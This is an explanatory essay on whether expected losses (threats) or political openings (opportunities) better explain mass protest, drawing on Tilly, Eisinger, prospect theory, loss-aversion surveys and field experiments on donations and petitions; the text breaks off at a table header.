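# Threat and opportunity as triggers of mass mobilization

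## What do "threat" and "opportunity" mean in the study of protest?

Mass mobilization is the process by which large numbers of people with a shared interest come to act together, giving time or money or taking risks. Sociologists and political scientists study it in strikes, marches, roadblocks and uprisings, and they have long disagreed about what sets it off. In the opportunity account, people act together when a change in their political surroundings makes action more likely to succeed, or easier or safer to attempt. In the threat account, they act together when they expect to lose something they have if they don't. The two accounts can lead to opposite forecasts. When a government shuts a group out of politics and starts taking away its benefits, the opportunity account gives reason to expect less protest, and the threat account gives reason to expect more. The disagreement now also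 bears on AI, since some people expect a visible danger to rouse public opposition and others expect the harms to arrive too gradually for opposition to form.

A puzzle about why large groups act at all underlies both accounts. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will naturally act on it. Suppose that every worker in an industry would gain from a higher wage. Each worker will receive it whether or not he joins the strike, and one striker more or less hardly alters the result, so a self-interested worker does best to stay at home and leave the effort to others, which is called free riding. Because everyone can reason this way, a large group may do nothing even when its members agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Olson allowed for exceptions when the group is small, when someone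 coerces its members, or when a "separate incentive" (now usually called a selective incentive) goes only to those who contribute. Oliver and Marwell (1988) challenged his view of group size in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. They argued that where the cost of a shared good hardly rises with the number who enjoy it, larger groups should act more often, since they have more resources and are more likely to contain a few highly interested people who can start the effort.

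### Why scholars looked for conditions that change

If Olson was right, inaction is normal and protest needs explaining. In *Protest and Political Opportunities*, the sociologist David Meyer (2004) traced how researchers moved from that problem to studying political conditions. In the 1950s, with fascism in mind, many researchers had treated mass movements as irrational outbursts by people with few ties to ordinary associations. Studies of activists in the 1960s undermined that view. Members of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, for example, tended to belong to many other organizations. Researchers then turned to how organizers recruit people despite free riding, and mostly treated political conditions as constant.

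That left the timing of protest unexplained. Poverty and discrimination can last for decades, while protest against them comes in bursts, and in some cities but not others. A constant hardship cannot by itself explain why protest breaks out in a particular year, so from the early 1970s a number of scholars looked for an explanation in political conditions that vary.

### Opportunity

According to Meyer, the political scientist Peter Eisinger was the first to explicitly use the idea of political opportunity. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, Eisinger (1972) proposed that what groups do depends on their own resources and also on "the openings, weak spots, barriers, and resources of the political system itself". He called these features together the structure of political opportunities. The structure is relatively open in a city where small electoral districts give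 minorities a chance of a council seat and officials respond to requests. It is relatively closed where a few people hold power and ignore everyone else.

Eisinger tested two hypotheses. The first is that protest is simply a product of frustration, so the more closed a city is, the more protest it should have. The second is that protest peaks in cities that mix open and closed features, because people there have learned that they can influence the system, but change comes more slowly than they expect. He and his assistants read six months of local newspapers from 1968 in 43 cities of between 100,000 and one million people, and found 120 protests aimed at local government. Both the number of protests and their intensity fitted the second hypothesis better. The sample is small, with fewer than three protests per city on average, and the study compares different cities at one time instead of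 following any single city as it opened up. The result also applies only to protest in a narrow sense that excludes riots. Eisinger deliberately left riots out, partly because earlier studies had found no link between them and the features of local politics that interested him, although Meyer's review describes riots as his subject.

Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) widened the idea to cover comparisons between nations and changes over time, and it put opportunity and threat under a joint heading. Much of the later research took up only opportunity, and Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the American civil rights movement became the model. In Meyer's summary, McAdam held that Black activism grew forceful only once outside conditions allowed it. The cotton economy collapsed, many African Americans moved to Northern cities where their votes counted for more, and lynchings declined,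 which made organizing less dangerous. The Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* then gave people a sense that change was possible. Sidney Tarrow gave a similar account of Italy between 1965 and 1975, where openings in government made it easier to act and the first groups to mobilize encouraged others to follow.

From such cases scholars drew up a list of the things that make for an opening. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, gives the five usual dimensions:

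- conflict within the elite, which may leave one faction looking for outside support;
- access to institutions such as courts, councils and legislatures;
- changing electoral alignments, as when a party begins to need a group's votes;
- allies outside the group who can lend it money, protection or standing;
- declining repression, so that those who take part run a smaller risk.

The list is not quite settled. Almeida himself moves allies out of it and counts them among a group's resources, since winning allies depends partly on the group's own efforts. Others have added the number of independent centres of power within a regime. Meyer worried about this habit of adding elements, and recalled his and William Gamson's 1996 warning that the concept risked becoming "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". A researcher who starts with a protest and then looks for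 whatever might have helped it will nearly always find something. To have any content, the theory must also identify opportunities that nobody used.

### Threat

In this literature, a threat is a loss that a group expects to suffer if it does not act. In his chapter, Almeida tries to list the kinds of threat, as scholars had already done for opportunity. He distinguishes four structural forms, which are conditions that an observer could in principle record without asking people how they feel.

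Economic problems are the most familiar form of threat. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Argentina suffered job losses on the scale of the American Depression, and its unemployed workers built one of the largest movements in Latin America. A second form is damage to health or the environment. Indigenous communities from Guatemala to the Philippines, for example, have fought mines that they expect to ruin their ancestral lands. A third is the erosion of rights. After soldiers removed the elected president of Honduras in 2009, opponents of the coup kept up the largest mobilizations in the country's history until he returned in 2011. Some marches reportedly drew 400,000 people. The last is state repression. Almeida's example from the United States is Black Lives Matter, which activists launched after repeated police abuse of African Americans and which reportedly had 37 chapters by late 2016.

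Almeida offers the scheme as a guide to where to look and does not claim that it is exhaustive. The scheme shares a weakness with the early work on opportunity, because nearly all its examples are threats that people resisted. He says that many threats lead to no campaign, but a catalogue of protests cannot show how many.

In *Threat (and Opportunity)*, Jack Goldstone and Charles Tilly (2001) also distinguish the general threat a group faces if it stays passive from the repressive threat it faces if it acts. For tenants who will be evicted unless they resist, eviction is the general threat and arrest for resisting is the repressive threat. Writers who use "threat" with no adjective usually mean the general kind, also called the cost of inaction.

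Their South African case includes both kinds of threat, as well as opportunities. During the 1980s local councils raised rents, evicted people who could not pay and razed shacks, losses that Black residents would suffer whether or not they protested. Security forces also watched militants more closely, and the government declared a state of emergency in July 1985 and detained thousands of activists without trial. Yet Black trade unions had become legal, international support was growing, and a failed attempt to win over Coloured and Indian citizens by giving them their own parliaments had made blanket repression harder to manage. The United Democratic Front, a coalition of 575 organizations, formed in these years, and Black mobilization accelerated through the decade.

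### Why a threat is more than a missing opportunity

Threat and opportunity are not opposites, and simple arithmetic can show why more of one does not necessarily mean less of the other. The arithmetic is a teaching device, not any author's formula, though it is in the spirit of Eisinger, who called protest the product of a cost-benefit calculation.

Let p be the chance that collective action succeeds, G the gain that the group seeks, D the loss that success would avert, and C the cost of acting. A group that stays passive loses D. A group that acts pays C in any case. With probability p it wins G and averts the loss, and with probability 1 − p it loses D after all. Acting is therefore worth pG − (1 − p)D − C, and staying passive is worth −D. The first is larger than the second when

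p(G + D) > C.

Opportunity affects p, the chance of success, and C, the cost. Allies or a divided elite raise p, and a decline in repression lowers C. General threat affects D, and repressive threat affects C.

A group that has one chance in five of winning a gain worth 10, at a cost of 3, and has nothing to lose by waiting will not act, because the left side of the inequality is only 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the group then learns that it will lose something worth 10 unless it wins, the left side becomes 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the group acts, although its chance of success and the cost are unchanged. Without any threat (D = 0), an opening that doubles the chance of success to 0.4 also raises the left side to 4. If the government then raises the cost of protest to 5, neither the threat nor the opening is enough by itself, but together they give 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the group acts despite the repression. South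 Africa in the 1980s looks something like this last case, though nobody could put real numbers on it.

In this arithmetic, repressive threat is the reverse of an opportunity, since "declining repression" and "rising repression" are changes in the same quantity, C. General threat, by contrast, can grow without any change in opportunity. Its effect still depends on the chance of success, because p multiplies D. People who are certain that they cannot stop a loss gain nothing by fighting it, however large the loss.

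Repression can add to either C or D, which explains why it is listed both as a cause of protest and as something that suppresses it. Police violence adds to C if people face it only when they march, and to D if they face it in their daily lives, because staying at home doesn't protect them from it. The same police force may do both. Consistent with this, Almeida reports that repression sometimes ends protest and sometimes encourages it.

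Losing political rights has a mixed effect too. When a government cancels an election, it closes a channel of influence, which lowers p, and takes away something people value, which raises D. In the example above, if p falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while D rises from 0 to 10, the left side stays at 4. A researcher who records only the closed channel will expect protest to fall, while one who records only the lost right will expect it to rise. Such differences in classification have made published findings harder to interpret. Meyer notes that Nella Van Dyke and Sarah Soule, who studied militia groups in American states, treated threat as part of political opportunity and found support for the theory. David Snow and colleagues, who studied protest by homeless people, credited the effect of grievances to a rival theory and found political opportunity inadequate.

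The inequality leaves out at least two things. It treats the group as a single decision-maker, but Olson argued that groups don't decide as one and that a member may stay at home even if acting together would benefit the group. It also gives a loss of 10 the same weight as a gain of 10, whereas Tilly held that a given amount of threat produces more collective action than the same amount of opportunity.

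### Grievances, triggers and results

"Grievance", "threat" and "trigger" are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. A grievance is a trouble that people already have. Almeida quotes David Snow and Sarah Soule, who define grievances as "troublesome matters or conditions, and the feelings associated with them". Grievances can persist for a generation without protest. A threat is a future harm that will make an existing grievance worse, or create a new one, unless someone prevents it. A trigger is the particular event, usually with a known date, after which people begin to act.

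Costa Rica in 1983 shows the difference between a grievance, a threat and a trigger. According to *Globalization and Collective Action* (Almeida, 2010), the country was in a debt crisis when its government reached an agreement with the International Monetary Fund in late 1982 to raise household electricity rates in steps. The strain of the crisis was the grievance, the increases still to come were the threat, and the new tariff that took effect in February 1983 was the trigger. The response was not immediate, but by May neighbourhood groups were running a national campaign to return rates to their level of the previous December. In early June they blocked the main roads until the government agreed to negotiate.

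Such rises were a common trigger at the time. Almeida cites a study by John Walton of 22 major austerity protests around the world between 1976 and 1987, of which 19 followed a sharp increase in the cost of living. The figure covers only protests that took place, so it doesn't show how many price rises people put up with quietly. A trigger can also be good news. Tarrow (2011), in *Power in Movement*, points to the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, where Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms set off a burst of organized political activity outside the state.

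Meyer insists on separating the question of whether protest breaks out from the question of whether it works, because the conditions that favour one may work against the other. In his research on the American movement against nuclear weapons, activists drew their largest following when government policy looked most bellicose and the normal routes of influence seemed shut, which was also when they were least likely to get the policy they wanted. Visible activism faded when the White House welcomed them in. Meyer also cites a study by McAdam and Yang Su, which found that protest against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote on the war more often but not to vote to end it. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) compared protest, the founding of organizations and policy results for civil rights, and found that the apparent effect of opportunity varied significantly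 depending on which of these they were trying to explain.

Success is harder to recognize when a movement is defending something. A group that sought a new right can point to the law that granted it, but if a group tried to prevent a loss, the only evidence of success may be an unchanged law, and an observer has to judge whether that law would have changed without the protest. Failure is sometimes easier to recognize, as in March 2005, when students, unions and Mayan organizations in Guatemala kept up a month of marches and roadblocks against a free trade agreement with the United States and the legislature approved it anyway.

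## Why might a looming loss mobilize more people than an equal gain?

The claim that a threat produces more collective action than an equal opportunity comes from a few pages of *From Mobilization to Revolution*, where Tilly developed it from two diagrams. He imagined a group that regularly deals with a government and rival groups, and asked how much collective action it would take as its prospects changed. For simplicity, he assumed that the group judges the future by the recent past, so it expects more attacks if attacks on its interests have been increasing, and more concessions if officials have been giving way to its requests.

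### Tilly's two curves

The horizontal axis of the first diagram shows how far the group expects its position to change, from −1, where it loses everything it cares about, through 0, where nothing changes, to +1, where it gets everything it wants. Tilly multiplied the size of the expected change by the probability that a gain will happen if the group acts, or that a loss will happen if it does not. The larger the product, ignoring its sign, the more collective action he expected. An even chance of losing 0.4 and an even chance of gaining 0.4 both give 0.2, so in this first version they lead to the same amount of action.

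On the threat side, the product leaves out the chance that resistance would work, the p in p(G + D) > C. A village that is certain to lose its land and certain to fail if it resists therefore has the highest possible product. Elsewhere in his model, Tilly dealt with a group's power to get results, so the omission isn't a mistake, but the diagrams alone are not enough to predict how much a particular group will do.

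Tilly thought that collective action probably rises more steeply with the size of a threat than with the size of an opportunity. In his diagram of this relationship, a threatened group acts as much as its resources allow well before the threat is large enough to destroy it. He added that the difference grows over longer periods, because people organize faster to defend themselves than to pursue a gain.

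Charles Tilly gave three reasons why a threat might mobilize more people than an equal opportunity. First, a group can usually defend itself through its existing routines, but it often has to organize differently to pursue something new. European peasants could use their village networks to gather and chase out a tax collector, but had much more trouble sending a delegation to the capital to demand lower taxes. Second, groups inflate the value of what they have when someone tries to take it, so losing the village common counts for more than gaining a common of the same size. Third, a group is more likely to see a threat to one of its interests as a sign that many others are in danger than to see one opportunity as a sign of many more.

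The first of these explanations is about how hard it is to organize, the second about how people value things, and the third about what people infer from events, so evidence against one doesn't refute the others. The first probably has the most exceptions, since scattered people with no shared routines would have to organize from scratch to prevent a loss as well as to pursue a gain. Tilly himself raised a related objection to James Davies's argument that people tend to rebel when a long period of improvement gives way to a sharp decline. He replied that only highly mobilized groups respond quickly to a decline.

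He called his three points "not established verities, but hypotheses", and they are harder to test than they look. He put "same" in quotation marks when he compared a threat with the "same" amount of opportunity, and he later conceded that without some way of equating different collective goods, his model would apply only to the simplest situations. An acre lost is easy to compare with an acre gained, but it is much less clear how large a promise of voting rights would have to be to equal a threatened rise in rents.

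### Prospect theory and the weight of a loss

The year after Tilly's book appeared, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. It offers a psychological basis for Tilly's second reason. Almeida notes that in 1998 David Snow and colleagues used prospect theory to argue that groups facing losses have a stronger motive to act together than groups with a chance of new gains. Their own theory was about disruptions of daily routine.

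In prospect theory, people don't judge an outcome by how well off it leaves them overall. They judge it as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often the status quo. They weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency known as loss aversion, and each further dollar matters less to them than the one before, whether they are gaining or losing. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put these ideas into a formula for the felt value v of an outcome x:

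v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

A gain of $100 has a felt value of about 58 (100^0.88 ≈ 57.5), while a loss of the same amount has a felt value of about −130, 2.25 times as large in magnitude.

These figures are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat fee and did not win or lose money on their choices. A simpler result from the same students is similar. The median student would accept a gamble with an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was winning at least $202.

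Protesting can itself bring losses, such as a fine, an injury or a lost day's pay, so these must be multiplied by 2.25 along with the threatened loss. Suppose that a group has an even chance of success, that protesting brings a loss of 3 whether or not it succeeds, and that felt value is proportional to size, except that losses count 2.25 times as much. If the group is seeking a gain of 10, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the felt loss from protesting is 2.25 × 3 = 6.75, so the group stays at home. If it is trying to avert a loss of 10, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 22.5 = 11.25, which is more than 6.75, so the group acts. A group that weighed gains and losses equally would act in both cases, since 5 is more than 3.

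Under these assumptions, which are an illustration and not any author's model, loss aversion makes a threat more mobilizing than an opportunity only because it discourages people from pursuing gains. When people face a threat, both what they stand to lose and the cost of acting count as losses, so the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 applies to both and cancels out. They then resist the threat exactly when someone without loss aversion would. The result changes if they don't experience the cost of acting as a loss, as may be true of someone who enjoys marching with friends.

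### Taking bigger risks to avoid a loss

Prospect theory makes a separate claim about risk, which could explain why people resist a threat more fiercely than a plain calculation would justify. Loss aversion by itself makes people cautious, because they turn down gambles that could leave them worse off. But when every option involves a loss, people often prefer to gamble. By the formula above, a certain loss of $50 has a felt value of about −70, while an even chance of losing $100 or nothing has a felt value of about −65. The gamble feels less bad, although the average loss is the same. For gains the preference reverses, and a certain $50 (about 31) feels better than an even chance of $100 or nothing (about 29). These figures leave out Tversky and Kahneman's further adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.

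That adjustment matters when a loss is unlikely. In their experiment, 87% of choices were risk-seeking when the chance of a loss was one half or more, but 80% were risk-averse when it was one in ten or less. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect people to take great risks over a danger they consider remote.

A tenant who expects to be evicted seems to face the first kind of choice. He can do nothing and almost certainly lose his home, or he can resist and risk both eviction and prison for a chance to keep it. Berejikian (1992), in *Revolutionary Collective Action and the Agent-Structure Problem*, used this part of the theory to explain revolt. Scholars had mostly tried to derive revolutions from either individual calculation or large social structures, and he thought both approaches led to inconsistencies or left cases unexplained. The individual approach faces the "paradox of revolution",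 which is the free-rider problem applied to revolt. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in a review of fifty years of rational-choice work, trace this paradox to Olson and Gordon Tullock.

Berejikian proposed that people make decisions by different rules in different structural contexts. By the logic of prospect theory, people who see their options as gains will avoid the risk of revolt, while people who see them as losses may accept it. The same peasant could be quiet for years and later rebel without any change in character. Berejikian also saw a new role for ideology, which could plausibly affect what people regard as a loss.

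### From one person's choice to a group's

The gamble fits the tenant's position well only if he is choosing for the whole building. In a building of 200 households, he can free ride like Olson's worker. Fear of losing his home may make him care more about the result without making his contribution any more decisive. Berejikian's argument can explain why someone would be willing to take a risk, but that person may still prefer to leave the risk to his neighbours.

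An appetite for risk may even make cooperation harder. In *Revolution and Risk*, Snijders and Raub (1998) showed that cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to sustain among players who dislike risk. In this game, each of two players does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Roughly, a player who exploits the other takes a high payoff at once and risks what will follow, while a cautious player prefers the steadier returns from cooperating. If people seek risk when facing losses, they should therefore find it harder to cooperate over losses than over gains. In the experiment, risk-averse players did cooperate more, but after allowing for attitudes to risk, Snijders and Raub found no difference in cooperation between gains and losses.

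Other laboratory results conflict. Ispano and Schwardmann had people play the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum and the one who claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player has a reason to undercut the other, even though both would do well if both claimed a lot. People cooperated substantially more over losses than over gains. But *Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss*, by Sun, Guo and colleagues, reports three studies using Prisoner's Dilemmas in which people cooperated less over losses.

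The difference between the games may explain some of the conflict between their results. The Prisoner's Dilemmas also differ from protest. Sun and colleagues defined a loss dilemma as one in which every outcome leaves the players worse off than the status quo, whereas protesters can sometimes hope to avoid the loss altogether, for example by forcing a government to withdraw a price rise. Still, these experiments offer little support for a general rule that people cooperate more readily to avoid losses than to secure gains.

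### What counts as a loss?

All these predictions depend on knowing the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing, the step in which people interpret their options before weighing them. A laboratory researcher can describe an outcome as a loss of $10 and expect most people to see it that way, but in politics people argue about what they had and what they were entitled to.

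People may also count an unmet expectation as a loss. A worker who expected a raise and doesn't get one has the same income as before, but he may feel that his employer has taken something from him. A chapter on Iran, *Great expectations* (2010), allows for this in its treatment of political instability by using the relative price of oil, rather than the status quo, as the reference point. Allowing different reference points makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. A researcher who can choose the reference point after a protest has broken out can interpret nearly any demand for something new as a demand for something owed. Meyer's warning about the concept of opportunity applies here too.

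People living in the same place may choose different reference points. *Support and Nonsupport for Nationalist Rebellion* draws on interviews with supporters and non-supporters of rebellion in Northern Ireland in 1998 and in the West Bank and Gaza Strip in 1999, and relates their views of violence to how they defined their reference points. Territorial demands seemed to be an important factor. Such interviews are better than guessing the reference point from the outcome, but people who have already taken a side may adjust their account of what they have lost to fit that side.

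The psychologists Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, propose a different reference point. When someone chooses between a gamble and a certain outcome, they take the reference point to be the certain outcome, which is what he gets if he refuses the gamble. For a tenant who is sure to lose his home if he does nothing, the reference point is eviction, so keeping the home would count as a gain. In their theory, how good or bad a person feels about the certain outcome predicts how sensitive he will be to losses and to gains. A tenant who dreads eviction might therefore still take a risk, but the reason could be the attraction of escaping eviction rather than loss aversion.

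### How many people are loss-averse?

Another objection is that many people don't weigh losses more heavily than gains. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured attitudes to losses in three representative surveys of Americans, with about 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. They classed as loss-tolerant anyone who gave losses less weight than gains, which means a number below 1 instead of 2.25 in the formula. The loss-tolerant share was 57%, 47% and 55% in the three surveys, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% among students who answered very similar questions.

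In one of their questions, participants could accept or decline a gamble with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The gamble loses a dollar on average, yet 60% of the representative sample accepted it, compared with 28% of the students. Experts who tried to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the general population to accept. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this, because when no loss was possible, only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90.

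The result weakens explanations of mass protest that rely on a nearly universal aversion to loss, particularly since the usual figure of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students. Loss tolerance was more common among people with low incomes, little education or a recent financial shock. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people may get used to repeated losses. If so, the people whom economic threats hit most often might react less sharply than the theory implies. This is speculative, since the surveys show correlations and did not cover protest.

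Defenders of the theory can point out that Chapman and colleagues say their results do not challenge the key insights of prospect theory. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 150 studies in which losses counted on average 1.96 times as much as gains, though they suspect that student samples and the design of earlier studies inflated that average. One earlier survey of a general population, for example, found strong loss aversion but never offered participants a gamble that would lose money on average, so it could hardly have detected much loss tolerance. Another finding from Chapman and colleagues helps Berejikian more. When they allowed attitudes to risk to differ between gains and losses, 60% of people avoided risk over gains and sought it over losses, which is the pattern his argument needs.

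Winning or losing $10 in a survey seems very unlike losing a home or a livelihood. This weakens the survey evidence against loss aversion, but also most of the evidence for it, which comes from modest or hypothetical sums too. A better defense is that a mass protest doesn't need most people to take part, so if half of a city's residents are loss-averse, that is far more than any march requires.

Some evidence comes from people who took much larger risks. In *Ordinary People, Extraordinary Risks*, Tezcür tested a hypothesis based on prospect theory, using biographical records of 8,266 Kurdish militants and interviews with their relatives. Perceiving a threat to the group mattered among people with a sense of efficacy, roughly the belief that their actions could make a difference. Social commitments and identities hardened by state repression also mattered. Records of people who joined cannot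 by themselves show how many others felt equally threatened but stayed at home.

Tilly's claim could hold even if loss aversion turned out to be weak, because his first and third reasons don't depend on it. Villagers who care as much about gaining an acre as about losing one may still find it easier to block a surveyor than to petition for new land. Experiments that compare appeals about losses with appeals about gains therefore test only part of his argument.

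### Why Tilly expected politics to be conservative

Tilly believed that the asymmetry "produces a deep conservatism in every polity". By a polity he meant the government and the groups with routine access to it, and he called those groups members. Conservatism here means that members resist changes in who holds power, whatever their politics. When an excluded group seeks entry, its gain is often some member's loss. If both sides value what is at stake equally, the members will fight harder to keep it than the newcomers will to get it. Members resist expulsion most of all, and they also oppose admitting groups whose interests conflict with their own.

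Tilly illustrated this with Max Heirich's study of the University of California at Berkeley. In 1965 a fraternity won a campus contest with an obscene entry, and around the same time activists from the Free Speech Movement paraded signs bearing an obscene word. One faculty member was angry only about the activists, and explained that the fraternity boys would go back to being respectable members of society, while the activists wanted to tear it down. In Tilly's reading, recognizing the activists' claimed right would have tended to admit them to the university's polity and change the terms of membership for everyone.

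He also cited William Gamson's study of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. The groups that won acceptance tended not to demand the displacement of other groups, which fits the idea that members resist hardest when they stand to lose their place. Of the groups that gained some acceptance, 80% also won new advantages, compared with 21% of those that gained none. But Gamson's figures measure results, not how hard the members fought, and modest demands may succeed for other reasons.

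The inference also depends on the reference point. Tilly drew on Arthur Stinchcombe's observation that leaders are especially likely to tolerate unlimited means of combat when they think their organization is getting less than it is due. Outsiders who believe they have been denied a right may therefore fight as hard as members defending a privilege.

Even a vigorous defence does not necessarily preserve the status quo. In August 1765, crowds in the English county of Suffolk spent a week tearing down workhouses, where the authorities had begun to confine poor people who used to receive relief at home. The old payments were miserable, but the poor regarded them as a right, and the crowds demanded that the authorities maintain the poor "as usual". Tilly saw this as typical of eighteenth-century Britain, where ordinary people usually acted together to defend older local rights against an expanding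 market and state. These people were mostly outside the polity, and they lost in the long run.

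## Do people take political action more readily when told they stand to lose?

If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, an organization should get more help by warning its supporters about a right they may lose than by telling them about a right they may win. Researchers have tested this by sending different messages to randomly chosen people, so any difference in response should come from the message rather than from the kind of person who read it. In some experiments they ask people what they would be willing to do, while in others they count signatures, donations or votes, which is a stricter test because saying you would act is easier than acting.

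### Losses, gains and blame

Bergstrand (2014), in *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances*, used an experiment to compare how people react to different kinds of grievance, including those about losses and those about gains. A town whose clinic closes has a grievance about a loss, for example, while a town that wants its first clinic has a grievance about a gain. Participants judged grievances about losses to be more immoral, unjust and important. They also felt stronger emotions about them, thought the public was more supportive, and were more willing to engage in activism.

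The other comparison concerned omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than the same harm caused by a failure to act. People will probably condemn a company that pours a chemical into a river more than one that notices a leak and ignores it, even if the damage is identical. Participants in Bergstrand's experiment saw grievances caused by action as more immoral, unjust and important than those caused by inaction. They also blamed the perpetrators more and were more willing to join a campaign.

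Tilly's curves depend only on the size and probability of a loss, not on whether it results from action or inaction. If omission bias carries over to protest, two villages that expect to lose the same amount of water may react differently if a mining company is draining one village's supply and officials are letting the other's pipes rust.

The finding about public support is harder to interpret. People who think most others share their view may join a campaign because they expect it to succeed, or stay home because they expect it to succeed without them. We can't tell from a measure of willingness which effect would be stronger once joining took up people's free time.

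### More persuasive but less mobilizing

Levine and Kline (2019), in *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*, tried to recruit people to act on climate change. They found that arguments about losses could be more persuasive than arguments about gains and still mobilize fewer people.

In May 2016 Levine and Kline emailed women over 25 whose addresses came from Care2, a petition website, and asked them to sign a petition for clean energy in their state. One version of the email said only that climate change was real and that new policies were needed. A second added that action would reduce the risk of rising seas, droughts, floods, food and water shortages, and illness from heat. A third instead added that clean energy would cut pollution and make society healthier. Levine and Kline could not see who had opened the email, so they compared signing rates among all the women they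 had sent it to. This makes any difference between the versions look smaller than it was among those who read them.

That November they gave similar texts to 526 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked whether they would join the climate group 350.org. Anyone who said yes would go to the group's sign-up page at the end of the survey. Saying yes was a stronger commitment than answering a hypothetical question, but a weaker one than signing up.

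Levine and Kline suggest that a message about losses can remind people of what they already lack. Someone who has recently been ill, or is looking after a sick relative, reads about disease and shortages and thinks of what poor health keeps her from doing. The message makes her more aware of the problem but less inclined to take on anything new. In the November survey, the people discouraged by the loss message were those with a health emergency in their household during the past year.

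A further survey in 2018 tested the first half of this explanation. Among people with a recent health emergency, the loss message increased agreement that the text made them think about things they could not do because of their own or their family's health (estimated difference 0.11, p = 0.04). It had no such effect on other people (−0.01, p = 0.80). People with a recent emergency also agreed more that the text reminded them of something they could lose when they read the loss message. The message therefore made the danger more vivid to the same kind of people who, in 2016, had been less willing to join after reading about losses.

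The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Participants in the 2018 survey were not asked to act, so the evidence for the two halves of the explanation comes from different people, and Levine and Kline say the survey was not a true test of the mechanism. In the 2016 survey, between 36% and 44% of each group reported a health emergency, which leaves only about 60 to 80 such people per message. The messages also differed in subject, not just framing. The loss version was about a changing climate, while the gain version was mainly about cleaner air and water, which someone could want without worrying much about the climate.

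### Eleven donors and thirty-nine postcards

Interest groups often raise money by warning of what their opponents are about to do. The idea that this works is an old one in political science. *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (Miller and Krosnick, 2004) cites several works, including John Mark Hansen's 1985 article on group membership, that argue that people who expect an unwanted change tend to join with others to protect the status quo. Membership figures record real decisions, but a group may recruit harder when its cause is in danger, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the threat from that of the recruiting.

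In a 2002 manuscript, Miller, Krosnick and two colleagues studied donations to groups concerned with the environment and gun control. They defined "policy change threat" as the belief that powerful people are mobilizing to change a policy in an unwanted direction, and "policy change opportunity" as the belief that they are mobilizing to change it in a wanted direction. They expected threat to motivate people more, partly because of prospect theory and partly because supporters who hear that powerful allies are already at work may free ride. Threat did increase contributions, especially among people with higher incomes and people who thought the issue important, while opportunity had no reliable effect. But these studies relied on what people said they had given or were willing to give.

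To measure actual donations, Miller and Krosnick worked with the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion-rights organization, in the late 1990s. They mailed letters to 9,000 women in one Ohio county who were registered Democrats but not NARAL members. The threat letter said that members of Congress were working to outlaw one abortion procedure and to ban all abortions except when the pregnancy endangered the woman's life. The opportunity letter said that members of Congress were working to end waiting periods and restrictions on insurance coverage. Both letters described real bills. The control letter mentioned neither set of bills. Every letter asked for a donation and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton supporting abortion rights, which the recipient could sign and return.

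| Letter | Delivered | Donors | Postcards returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations but not postcards, while opportunity increased postcards but not donations. The threat and opportunity letters differed by only one donor, which is too small a difference to show that they affected donations differently. The effect of threat on donations was significant only at the 10% level in a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test at 5%. The effect of opportunity on postcards met the same lenient standard, but a one-tailed test is harder to justify there because their hypotheses had predicted that threat would bring in more postcards.

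The control letter also complicates the comparison because it opened with the claim that a safe abortion was harder to obtain than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion. In the terms used earlier, it described a grievance, and the threat letter added a threat to it. Since both groups read bad news, the experiment measures only the added effect of warning people that worse may be coming.

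Miller and Krosnick suggested that recipients may have chosen between donating and sending a postcard based on which they thought would work. A woman who learns that Congress may restrict abortion might prefer to pay a lobbying group to fight back, since Congress can override a president's veto. If allies in Congress are already pushing a bill she likes, a postcard to a sympathetic president may seem more useful. Miller and Krosnick proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they had no data on what the women believed. They also thought the experiment probably understated the effect of threat. NARAL had written to these women many times without success, and people who receive one urgent warning after another may stop responding, an effect Miller and Krosnick called "threat fatigue". If so, alarming appeals might be good at recruiting new members but poor at keeping them active.

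### Calls to voters and to a governor's office

Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019), in *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, ran much larger experiments by telephone. Just before the 2010 American elections, callers in four states urged registered voters to take part. The reason given was to improve the economy and enjoy clean air and water in the positive script, and to avoid job losses and protect clean air and water in the negative one. Public records then showed who had voted.

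A message's effect may fade between a phone call and election day, so the other three experiments measured an action people could take immediately. Callers told likely supporters of an environmental campaign that their governor wanted to weaken a regulation, and offered to connect them to her office right then. The positive script described what the state would gain by keeping the regulation, such as new jobs or clean water, while the negative script described what the state would lose without it.

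| Experiment | People reached | Acted after positive script | Acted after negative script |
|---|---|---|---|
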